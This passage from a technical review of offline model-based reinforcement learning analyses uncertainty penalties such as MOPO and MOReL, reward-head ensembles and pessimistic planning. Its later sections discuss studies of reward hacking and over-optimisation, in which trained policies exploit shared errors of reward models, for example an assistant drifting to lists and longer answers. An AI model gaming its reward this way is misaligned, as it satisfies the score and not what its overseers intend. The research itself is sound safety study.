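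The condition on $u$ is hard to meet. The simulated robots in the usual benchmark are deterministic, as Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) note in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A Gaussian prediction always has total variation distance 1 from a single point, however close its mean is. An admissible $u$ would therefore have to equal 1 everywhere on these tasks, which would penalise good and bad predictions equally. Yu and colleagues also give a version based on the distance between predicted and true states, but it requires a limit on how sharply the value function changes, which they say is generally impossible to verify. The theory therefore justifies the form of the penalty but not the size that MOPO uses in practice.

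### Adding a learned reward

If the agent has to rely on a reward head $\hat r$, the lemma no longer covers the whole error. The return is linear in the rewards, so the extra part is easy to write down:

$$J_{\hat T,\hat r}(\pi)-J_{T,r}(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}F^\pi_{\hat T}(s,a)\big[\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big]+\gamma\sum_{s,a}F^\pi_{\hat T}(s,a)\,G^\pi(s,a).$$

The first sum is the expected reward error along imagined rollouts. A penalty for uncertain dynamics need not cover it, so a valid penalty has to include a second estimator $u_r(s,a)\ge|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)|$:

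$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-u_r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a).$$

The chain of inequalities then holds as before, with $u_r+\lambda u$ in place of $\lambda u$. The lower bound holds if $u_r$ covers overestimates of the reward. The comparison with other policies also requires $u_r$ to cover underestimates, because the planner may miss a good policy whose estimated rewards are too low.

In this formula a reward error counts once and a dynamics error $\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times, which is 99 for $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$.

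In their footnote on unknown rewards, Yu and colleagues propose a single estimator that bounds the error on the next state and the reward together. This is valid because the quantity that must not be overestimated is now $r+\gamma V^\pi(s')$, which also lies between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the same argument applies to the joint distribution. But the penalty can be far larger than the error. Suppose the true reward is always 0.50 and the reward head always predicts 0.51. The two joint distributions do not overlap, so with the numbers above the penalty for this error of 0.01 is the maximum, 100, whereas a separate reward estimator would subtract 0.01.

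### What MOPO subtracts in practice

MOPO's ensemble has seven networks, and the five with the lowest error on held-out data generate the rollouts. The penalty is

$$u(s,a)=\max_i\big\lVert\Sigma^i(s,a)\big\rVert_F,$$

where $\Sigma^i$ is the spread that network $i$ predicts for each coordinate of the next state and for the reward, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squares. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee, and they set $\lambda$ by trial.

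Reward uncertainty enters this formula, but only as one coordinate among many. The simulated runner halfcheetah has 17 state coordinates. If each has a spread of 0.1, their norm is $\sqrt{17\times0.01}\approx0.41$. Adding a reward coordinate with a spread of 0.5 raises the norm only to $\sqrt{0.17+0.25}\approx0.65$. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty therefore rises by only 0.24, even though the reward is five times as uncertain as any state coordinate. Raising the spread of every state coordinate from 0.1 to 0.16 would have about the same effect. The total penalty exceeds the reward's own spread of 0.5, but by only 0.15, which is less than the 0.41 that the dynamics contributed alone.

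The balance also depends on units. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten without normalising the outputs, the reward's spread becomes 5 and dominates the norm, even though the agent has the same information as before.

It is also odd that $u$ measures the spread that each network predicts for its own output, rather than the disagreement between networks. In a random environment, this would penalise randomness as well as the model's errors, but a deterministic simulator has no randomness, so the predicted spread can serve as an estimate of error. When Yu and colleagues compared the two measures, they found similar performance on two standard datasets, but the predicted spread did better on two tasks that required new behaviour (4,017 against 3,577 on one, and 2,531 against 2,256 on the other).

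### MOReL's unknown region and HALT state

In Kidambi and colleagues' definition, MOReL's detector labels a state-action pair as known if the agent can guarantee that the learned and true next-state distributions differ by at most $\alpha$ in total variation distance. It labels every other pair as unknown, even if the model's prediction for that pair is accurate. In the modified, pessimistic process, unknown pairs lead to an inescapable state called HALT, where the agent receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.

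Let rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and set $\kappa=R$. Let $\hat J_p(\pi)$ be the return of $\pi$ in the pessimistic process, $d_0$ the total variation distance between the true and estimated starting states, and $\tau$ the time at which $\pi$ first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. Theorem 1 consists of two bounds:

$$\hat J_p(\pi)\le J(\pi)+\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}d_0+\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\alpha,$$

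$$\hat J_p(\pi)\ge J(\pi)-\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}d_0-\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\alpha-\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big].$$

The proof first compares the pessimistic process with a version that uses the true dynamics at known pairs. Runs of the two can be made to coincide at each step with probability at least $1-\alpha$, which produces the $\alpha$ terms. The proof then compares this version with the real environment. The two are identical until the policy reaches an unknown pair. After that, the pessimistic version gives a reward of $-R$ at every step, while the real environment gives at most $R$.

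The upper bound limits how far the pessimistic process can overrate any policy, and it contains no term for the unknown region. The lower bound limits how far the process may underrate a policy in exchange. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that enters the unknown region at step 10 may be underrated by 90 per cent of the full range of returns, while one that enters at step 500 may be underrated by less than 1 per cent. The model must also be very accurate on known pairs. With $R=1$, an $\alpha$ of only 0.001 allows an error of about 20, on returns that run from $-100$ to $100$.

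With plenty of data, the bound on MOReL's shortfall depends on how soon the best policy leaves the known region. Kidambi and colleagues construct a chain of states in which the data omit most of the actions that lead to the reward. They prove that no algorithm using only such data can improve on MOReL's worst-case bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

A learned reward would require a stricter detector that classifies a pair as known only if the predicted reward is also accurate to within some $\beta$. Both bounds would then loosen by $\beta/(1-\gamma)$. The HALT state helps against reward errors because the designer, rather than a network, sets its reward. In the formal definition, however, an unknown pair still yields its ordinary reward before the transition to HALT, so if a network predicted that reward, this one step would have no protection against reward errors.

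The detector in Kidambi and colleagues' experiments uses four dynamics networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predicted next states. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the rollout stops with a large negative reward. The detector doesn't check reward predictions, so a reward head could be badly wrong at a state-action pair where all four networks predict nearly the same next state.

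The choice of threshold shows both ways of going wrong. Kidambi and colleagues varied it on hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and compared the return in the pessimistic model with the return in the real simulator:

| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the dataset | Return in the pessimistic model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
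| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1.0 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No detector | 3,656 | 2,810 |

At thresholds up to 1.0, the model's return was lower than the real return, as a pessimistic estimate should be. Without a detector, the model's return was the highest in the table and exceeded the real return by 846. The strictest threshold was safe but gave the worst policy, partly because frequent early endings made the policy hard to optimise.

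### Soft penalty or hard stop

Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, whereas MOReL would end the rollout. This helps when the risky stretch is short and leads to good states. But a large enough error can outweigh a soft penalty. If a reward head overestimates the reward by 10 in some unfamiliar state and the penalty there is 3, the agent still gains 7 in predicted return for every step it stays. MOReL would cut off that gain at once if its detector flagged the state.

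The published scores for MOReL and MOPO can't be compared reliably. On D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour from simulated robots, Kidambi and colleagues reported an average of 64.4 for MOReL, which uses the hard stop, and 36.6 for MOPO. But Benechehab and colleagues point out that MOReL used a later version of the datasets, added the robot's forward velocity to its observations, and followed a different evaluation procedure.

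### MOPO's successes and failures

D4RL scales its scores so that 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Its locomotion tasks use three robots: halfcheetah, hopper and the two-legged walker2d. Each robot has four datasets: one from a random policy, one from a half-trained "medium" policy, one from that policy's training history ("mixed" or "medium-replay"), and one from a medium and an expert policy together. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, the unpenalised algorithm they had modified. MOPO had the higher average score on 11 of the 12 datasets.

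Some of MOPO's gains over MBPO were large. On halfcheetah medium-expert, MOPO scored 63.3 and MBPO 9.7, though MOPO's scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 38. The exception was hopper medium-expert, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0. Imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9 on the same data, so MOPO fell far short of the behaviour that Theorem 4.4 suggests it should match.

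Poor settings explain much of this failure. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, searched automatically for better penalty formulas, penalty weights, rollout lengths and ensemble sizes. On hopper medium-expert, the search kept MOPO's formula but raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 39 and the rollout length from 5 steps to 43, and the score rose to 105.8.

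| Dataset | Imitation | MBPO (no penalty) | MOPO as published | MOPO re-tuned by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah random | 2.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 31.7 |
| hopper medium | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 69.3 |
| walker2d medium | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 79.7 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 104.2 |
| hopper medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 105.8 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 65.2 |

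The re-tuned agents used different settings for each dataset, and a designer without access to the environment could not easily find those settings. Lu and colleagues reached an average of 49.0 across all 12 datasets with one fixed recipe that adjusted the penalty weight automatically.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether MOPO could learn a task that the data did not demonstrate. They took recordings of halfcheetah learning to run and recalculated every reward with a bonus for height, so that the best behaviour was to jump while running. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO averaged 4,017. The same algorithm without the penalty averaged $-981$, with a standard deviation of 5,625 across six runs, so some runs went very well and others very badly.

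This tests extrapolation in the reward as well as in the dynamics, but the test is easy because the bonus was 15 times the body's height above its starting point. A less regular reward might not extend so well beyond the data. In a similar experiment, MOPO was trained on recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead and had to make it run at an angle. At 30 degrees MOPO beat the best recorded episode, but at 60 degrees it earned less than half as much as that episode, and at 90 degrees its average return was negative.

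### Which formula best tracks the model's errors

Lu and colleagues compared six uncertainty estimates from the literature. To see how each performs when a policy exploits the model, they trained policies without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each imagined state and action in the real simulator and recorded the error in the predicted next state. The table gives the rank correlation between each estimate and this error, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation.

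| Uncertainty estimate | halfcheetah | hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks (MOReL) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the whole ensemble | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble's standard deviation, which combines the predicted spreads with the disagreement between networks, did slightly better than MOPO's and MOReL's formulas. The last two estimates were nearly useless on halfcheetah. More worryingly, the correlation for the ensemble's standard deviation on halfcheetah fell from 0.82 on ordinary recordings from other policies to 0.61 on the exploiting policies' rollouts, which are the kind for which MOPO needs the estimate.

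These estimates also reflect more than distance from the data. Lu and colleagues tested how well they detect the worst 10 per cent of cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The ensemble's standard deviation scored 0.90 at detecting large dynamics errors and 0.79 at detecting points far from the dataset. The networks' predictions of the dynamics can agree and be correct even in a state unlike any in the data. If the reward is known, the policy can safely go there. But a learned reward head may still be wrong in that state, and a penalty for uncertain dynamics would be small. The experiment measured only errors in the predicted next state, so it doesn't show how well any of the six estimates would detect a wrong reward.

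MOPO may not need an ensemble. Benechehab and colleagues replaced it with one network per state coordinate, each of which also receives the coordinates already predicted. On hopper medium, their agent scored 67.0, compared with 14.1 for their ensemble version. The ensemble had overestimated its errors, while the new model's predicted spreads matched its errors more closely. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the study used only three runs per dataset and one robot, and reported each agent's best score during training.

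### A walking robot

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied MOPO's penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their world model has five output heads that each predict the next observation. In imagined rollouts of 100 steps, they subtract $\lambda$ times the variance between the five predicted means from the reward. The physical robot walked using the resulting policy.

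The policy worked with a penalty weight of $\lambda=1$, but the useful range was narrow. At $\lambda\le0.5$, the policy collected high imagined rewards but collided or failed to walk under the real dynamics. At $\lambda\ge2$, it stood still or made small, ineffective movements. Choosing the weight by imagined reward alone would have favoured a value that was too low.

ANYmal's reward is a hand-written formula rather than a learned head. It rewards the robot for following a commanded velocity and subtracts for effort, tilting and knee contacts. The reward could still be wrong, because it depends on when the knees and feet touch the ground, which the world model has to predict. The five heads cover only the ordinary observations, so the penalty did not include uncertainty about contacts and could not make up for unreliable contact predictions. The team recorded about an hour of data on the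 real robot, without contact labels. In an appendix, they report that training on these data alone was not fully stable, because the missing labels made the computed rewards noisy. Adding simulated data with contact labels helped.

### The case against pessimism

Pessimism can also prevent an agent from finding out that an unfamiliar action is better. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only plays of that machine. An ensemble of reward models gives similar predictions for the first machine, but its predictions for the second are about ten times as spread out. If the penalty for this uncertainty is large enough, the agent plays the first machine forever, however good the second one is. They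 propose instead a Bayesian agent, which maximises its average return over all the models in the ensemble and remembers what has happened so far. It tries the second machine briefly and then settles on the better one, risking a few plays for a possible gain over the rest of the game.

This example has no dynamics, so the penalty applies only to an uncertain learned reward, and the argument therefore applies directly to pessimistic reward heads. However, the argument holds only if the agent can observe its rewards after training and a mistake does little harm. A robot that breaks its leg on the first attempt cannot use what it has learned. The Bayesian agent would avoid such an attempt only if enough of its models predicted the damage. For actions absent from the data, the models' predictions depend on how the networks happen to generalise.

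Ni and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called NEUBAY. It trains 100 world models and uses a single one throughout each imagined rollout. A rollout often runs for hundreds of steps and stops when the uncertainty exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. Stopping carries no penalty, and after the last step the agent relies on its value head.

Long rollouts are essential because they reduce this reliance. In a rollout of $H$ steps, the value head's estimate has weight $\gamma^H$ in the training target. At $\gamma=0.99$, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. When Ni and colleagues lowered the uncertainty limit so that rollouts ended sooner, value estimates rose far above the returns the agents earned, and the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5. However, long rollouts rely more on the predicted rewards, which must stay accurate over hundreds of imagined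 steps.

Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY gave mixed results. Small penalties left the D4RL average almost unchanged, at about 80, and the largest reduced it to 57.4. A penalty raised the score on hopper medium from 54.2 to 105.8, but on the maze tasks where NEUBAY had some success, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. NEUBAY did best when the data were poor or fairly varied. It was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

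### Where benchmark scores stand

In Ni and colleagues' comparison, VIPO, a pessimistic model-based method from 2025, has the highest average on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, at 83.6. Four other pessimistic methods score between 80.0 and 81.5, and NEUBAY scores 80.1. MOPO now averages 70.3, about twice its original figure, so better data and settings have closed most of its original gap with the other methods. On NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data, VIPO leads NEUBAY by 73.3 to 64.7. On the AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and is rewarded only at the goal, the best pessimistic model-based method leads NEUBAY by 64.9 to 28.8.

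These scores are a somewhat optimistic guide to real offline use, because Ni and colleagues tuned their agent on its performance in the true environment, which a designer with only a fixed dataset could not do. They note that this is common practice for the methods they compared.

The locomotion tasks are also a weak test of reward heads, because their rewards depend mostly on forward speed, which changes smoothly and appears throughout the data. Sparse rewards are a harder test. When Lu and colleagues applied their re-tuned agents to a simulated hand that had to turn a pen or swing a hammer, the agents scored 50.6 and 23.3 on expert data. CQL, a pessimistic method without a world model, scored 107.0 and 86.7. Lu and colleagues suspect that the world model failed to capture the sparse rewards.

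## Penalising disagreement about the reward itself

MOPO and MOReL penalise uncertain dynamics, which gives little protection when the predicted state is right but its predicted reward is wrong. The most direct remedy is to train several reward heads $r_1,\dots,r_K$ on the same recorded rewards and lower the predicted reward wherever they disagree. Two rules are common:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)-\lambda\,\sigma_r(s,a)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde r(s,a)=\min_k r_k(s,a).$$

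Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the heads' predictions and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. With two heads, the lower prediction is exactly one standard deviation below the mean. With more heads, the lowest prediction tends to fall further below it. Using the minimum leaves no weight to tune, but adding heads tends to make the agent more pessimistic. Some methods subtract the variance instead of the standard deviation. Multiplying all rewards by ten then multiplies the penalty by a hundred, so the designer has to reset $\lambda$ whenever the reward units change.

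### When a penalty changes the choice

Like any uncertainty penalty, a penalty on reward disagreement affects the planner's choice only if it differs between plans. Subtracting the same amount at every step leaves the ranking of equally long plans unchanged. Suppose plan A has a predicted return of 10 and plan B of 8. The planner switches to B only if A's total penalty exceeds B's by more than 2, and the switch is an improvement only if A's return was overestimated by more than 2 relative to B's. If reward disagreement is unrelated to reward error, the penalty only adds noise to the choice.

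A uniform penalty can even do harm when plans differ in length, because a plan that ends the episode early incurs it fewer times. If each step has a predicted reward of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.1, the agent gets the highest penalised return by ending the episode at once.

The evidence suggests that disagreement does not reliably indicate error in rewards learned from human judgements. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

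### Several heads or several models

The least resource-intensive design attaches all the heads to one latent state. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) does this with a language model and ten linear heads, which have 20,480 trainable parameters in total. The ensemble takes up 9.34 gigabytes on disk, compared with about 90 for ten complete models.

Reward heads that share a latent state cannot distinguish situations that the encoder maps to the same state. If the encoder gives an open drawer and a closed drawer the same latent state, every head learns the average of the two rewards. Their predictions then agree closely but are wrong in both cases, and adding more heads does not expose the error.

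Heads trained on the same data can also become too similar. Linear heads on fixed features converge to the same fit wherever the data determine one, and keep their initial differences only along directions in which the data do not vary. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language-model rewards, trains small nonlinear heads with an extra term that ties each head to its own random starting weights. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) trains a reward ensemble for drone manoeuvres. The ensemble's members can collapse to identical predictions, so the paper adds a training term that holds their average standard deviation near a chosen target. The designer then sets the overall level of disagreement, so only its variation between states can carry information about error.

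RewardUQ found that the size of the underlying language model and its initial weights mattered most. By analogy, the quality of the latent state may matter more to a reward ensemble than the number of heads.

Completely separate world models avoid a shared encoder, but their reward disagreement is harder to interpret. Suppose two models have equally good reward heads, and one predicts that a ball will hit a brick a step later than the other. Over those two steps, their predicted rewards are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The rewards disagree as much as they can, although the reward heads didn't cause the disagreement. To measure disagreement about the reward alone, a designer has to give every head the same sequence of states.

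### Noise and ignorance

As with DreamerV3's value head, a wide spread predicted by a single reward head may only reflect randomness in the reward. If a lottery pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, a well-trained head will predict a standard deviation of 5 however many plays the dataset contains. The uncertainty about the average payout is smaller and shrinks with data. Its standard error is 2.5 after 4 plays and 0.16 after 1,000. Subtracting the predicted spread therefore makes an agent risk-averse, so it avoids even gambles whose average payout it has learned accurately, and doesn't protect it against a wrong reward head. Disagreement between heads is closer to the uncertainty about the average, though heads that all train on the same 4 plays may agree more than they should.

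Rewards that come from people also vary because people disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers reward estimates using both disagreement within an ensemble and the standard deviation across three simulated annotators. If annotators want different things, more data will not make their ratings agree, so the standard deviation can remain large even when the ensemble has learned their average rating accurately.

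### Pessimism at each step or over the whole plan

Suppose again that two heads predict rewards of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for a two-step plan. The lowest prediction is 0 at each step, so the sum of the per-step minima is 0. But each head predicts a total of 1, so the minimum of the sums is 1. In general,

$$\sum_t\min_k r_k(s_t,a_t)\;\le\;\min_k\sum_t r_k(s_t,a_t),$$

because the right-hand side has to use the same head throughout. Standard deviations behave similarly: the spread of the totals is never larger than the sum of the per-step spreads.

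Which score is better depends on how the heads can be wrong. If one head is right at both steps, the plan is worth 1, and per-step pessimism would wrongly make the agent choose a plan with a certain 0.4 at each step instead. If each head is wrong at the step where it predicts 1, the plan is worth 0, and only per-step pessimism gives it that score. Per-step pessimism gives the worst case when the true reward may match a different head's prediction at every step. This is too cautious for the two models that disagree only about when the ball arrives, since the brick breaks either way.

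The gap between a per-step penalty and a whole-plan penalty grows with the length of the plan. In a 16-step rollout without discounting, where $\lambda=1$ and the heads' standard deviation is 0.1 at every step, a per-step penalty subtracts 1.6 in total. If the disagreements at different steps are independent, a whole-plan penalty subtracts only $0.1\times\sqrt{16}=0.4$. If the same head is too high by the same amount at every step, the two penalties are equal.

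Per-step pessimism is easier to build into an agent because it produces an ordinary reward for each state and action, which the value head and policy can learn from as usual. A whole-plan score also depends on the rewards predicted earlier. Suppose two reward heads predict $(1,0)$ for the first step, and the second step offers a choice between $(0,1)$ and a certain 0.4. The first option brings the totals to $(1,1)$ and the second to $(1.4,0.4)$, so the first has the better minimum, 1 against 0.4. But an agent that replans after the first step, as TD-MPC does, compares only the remaining rewards. Their minimums are 0 and 0.4, so it switches to the second option. To follow the original plan, it would have to store each head's running total.

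Agents have used both forms. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) adds up a penalty over the steps of each candidate plan. *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues, 2021) works with whole returns. Its agent, LOVE, builds on Dreamer and trains several sets of dynamics, reward head and value head on a shared encoder. Each set predicts its own return $G_i$, and the policy maximises $\mu_G+\beta\sigma_G$, the mean of these returns plus $\beta$ times their standard deviation. Each set includes a value head, so the spread also covers rewards beyond the imagined steps. Seyde and colleagues note that a negative $\beta$ would give a safe version, but they built LOVE to explore and trained its exploring policy with a positive $\beta$.

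### A small experiment in Breakout

Van Wolfswinkel's (2024) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Acting in the Face of Uncertainty*, tested a reward-disagreement penalty inside tree search on Breakout from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. The world model learned from 5 million recorded frames, most of them from a nearly optimal player that sometimes moved at random. The agent ran 128 search simulations per move, each at most 32 steps deep. It had no value head, so the search used only predicted rewards and the penalty applied to its entire objective.

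The ensemble had five separately trained models, and the search subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of their reward predictions. Van Wolfswinkel compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions from one network while randomly switching off some of its neurons. Another method blocked the search from state-action pairs that were rare or absent in the dataset.

| Method | Mean score | Standard error |
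|---|---|---|
| Single model, no penalty | 6.28 | 0.44 |
| Five models, reward-disagreement penalty | 10.59 | 1.58 |
| Dropout | 5.61 | 0.34 |
| Rare state-action pairs blocked | 9.89 | 0.57 |

The ensemble improved the score only after the penalty was switched on, so averaging five models does not explain the improvement. The result is still weak evidence, because the comparison used three random seeds and the ensemble's lead of 4.3 points is about 2.6 times its standard error. The score of 10.59 also comes from the best of several penalty weights, all of which van Wolfswinkel tried in the game itself. The blocking method had an unfair advantage, because it used the real game to look up which states the search had reached.

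Too large a penalty reduced the ensemble's score to 0, probably because the reward is sparse. Most steps bring no reward, and the models should agree about those, so they disagree mainly when a brick breaks. If three of five models predict a reward of 1 and the others predict 0, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. At $\lambda=0.5$, the weight that worked best, the penalised reward is still 0.36. At $\lambda=2$ it is $-0.38$, so the search would avoid breaking the brick.

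The experiment does not isolate uncertainty about the reward. Each of the five models kept its own latent states throughout the search, and the agent combined them only when it predicted a reward. Part of the measured disagreement must therefore come from differences in the predicted states, including when the ball arrives.

### Few agents isolate reward disagreement

Other agents with learned world models leave the same question open. COPlanner measures uncertainty by the variance of next-state predictions and uses a single reward model. *IPD* (2026), an offline method that generates imagined plans as extra training data, also estimates epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of next-state models. In LOVE, the spread of returns combines differences in dynamics, reward and value. The survey *World Models* (2026) illustrates pessimistic planning with MOPO's penalty.

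A clean experiment would run one dynamics model, score its imagined states with several reward heads, and compare a penalty on disagreement among the heads with a penalty on disagreement about the next state. Published tests of this kind are rare. The closest substitutes are tests on language models, where there is no world model to confound the measurement.

### Reward ensembles for language models

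Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score responses. The reward model gives one score at the end of each response, so per-step and whole-plan pessimism are the same.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, simulated the human judge with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its judgements, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then used the ensembles either to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses or to train a language model by reinforcement learning.

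When the method picked the best response, taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance prevented over-optimisation, and the judge's score never fell as the search grew. Taking the plain mean did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, but removing it also required a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original model's behaviour. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

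*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less favourable results. It compared two kinds of reward-model ensemble. In one, the members shared their pretraining and differed only in the random seed for the final training on human preferences. In the other, the members were also pretrained separately. On a summarisation task, responses chosen by the mean score of the separately pretrained members beat the original model's summaries 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for members with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. Heads attached to one latent state share even more than the members with shared pretraining did, so they will probably gain less.

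Pessimism itself added little. The mean, the median and the mean minus a standard deviation performed similarly, and the minimum was generally worse. The two studies can be reconciled. Coste and colleagues mostly used small reward models, with 44 million parameters, and the case in which the mean failed had noisy labels. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the pessimistic rules did slightly better for their smaller models on the summarisation task. A penalty should help most when ensemble members make many errors that the others don't share.

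Eisenstein and colleagues also identify a problem with taking the minimum of rewards learned from comparisons. Adding a constant to both responses' scores doesn't change which one scores higher, so each reward model can end up with a different offset. The minimum may then always come from the model with the lowest offset, in which case the ensemble offers no protection. They solve this by pushing the sum of the two scores towards zero during training. The same problem arises in a control task with equally long recordings, because adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which recording scores higher. Heads trained on recorded rewards avoid it because the data fix the offset.

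### Errors that every head shares

Even separately pretrained reward models shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about 50 per cent of its answers came to be lists, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries became twice as long. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so there was little disagreement to penalise. Training had moved the responses far from the data, and the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

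Using ensemble members from different model families does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve mathematics problems with the average judgement of four models from different developers as its reward. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average judgement kept rising. The experiment did not subtract a penalty for disagreement, so it shows the limits of averaging but not how much a penalty would have helped.

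Afrin and Shihab's analysis explains why a penalty cannot fix a shared error. Write the error of head $k$ as $c+u_k$, where $c$ is common to all heads and the $u_k$ are independent with equal variance. For $K$ heads,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{K},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{K-1}{K}\operatorname{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the variance of the predictions across heads. Suppose there are five heads and $\operatorname{Var}(u)=1$. The expected disagreement is 0.8 whether the shared error has a variance of 0 or 1. But the variance of the mean's error is 0.2 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

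No method that uses only the heads' predictions can detect an error that all the heads share. If the true reward were higher by some amount $h(s,a)$ and every head's error were lower by the same amount, the predictions would not change. In the extreme case, all the heads learn the same wrong goal and agree perfectly. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

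If a planner picks the best-scoring of $N$ candidates and the error in the ensemble's mean is normally distributed with variance $v$, the expected overestimate is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln N}$. With 256 candidates and $\operatorname{Var}(c)=\operatorname{Var}(u)=1$, this bound is 4.7 for one head, 3.6 for five and 3.3 for infinitely many. Five heads therefore achieve most of the reduction that adding heads can provide, but most of the original bound remains even with infinitely many.

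*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for policies. As an ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the training process could produce. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ members. If the average of all those possible models is biased, the policy converges to the biased optimum.

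### Asking people where the reward is uncertain

A reward ensemble can also guide the collection of outside evidence. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) did this in a model-based agent with ReQueST, introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. ReQueST generates imagined behaviour with a learned world model, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of classifiers learns from these labels, and the agent then plans with the ensemble's average reward, with no penalty for disagreement.

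ReQueST generates four kinds of behaviour for labelling. One maximises disagreement between the classifiers, one minimises the predicted reward, and one explores situations unlike those already labelled. The fourth maximises the predicted reward, which helps find errors the classifiers share. If every classifier overrates the same behaviour, their disagreement is low, but the person still gets to label the behaviour because its predicted reward is high.

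Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task in which the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. During training it started near the goal, so it rarely came near the trap. In the test it started near the trap. An agent trained on ReQueST's imagined examples never entered the trap. Agents trained only on labelled situations they had reached during training failed 75 per cent of the time. A program that knew the true reward supplied all the labels, so the experiment does not show how well people would judge the imagined scenes, some of which could not occur in the real environment.

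## Penalising the value estimate

A penalty on reward disagreement covers only the steps the planner simulates. After those steps, agents such as TD-MPC2 rely on the value head, which usually contributes most of a plan's score.

### How much of a plan's score is value

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, uses a discount of 0.99 and plans three steps ahead. If all its predictions are correct, the score of a plan is

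$$\underbrace{1+0.99+0.99^2}_{2.97}\;+\;\underbrace{0.99^3\times 100}_{97.03}\;=\;100.$$

A penalty on the three predicted rewards does not cover the terminal value, which makes up 97 per cent of this score. Overestimating the terminal value by about 3 per cent adds as much to the score as all three rewards together. With constant rewards, the terminal value's share is $\gamma^H$ for a plan of $H$ steps, so at this discount a plan would need 69 steps to bring the share down to half.

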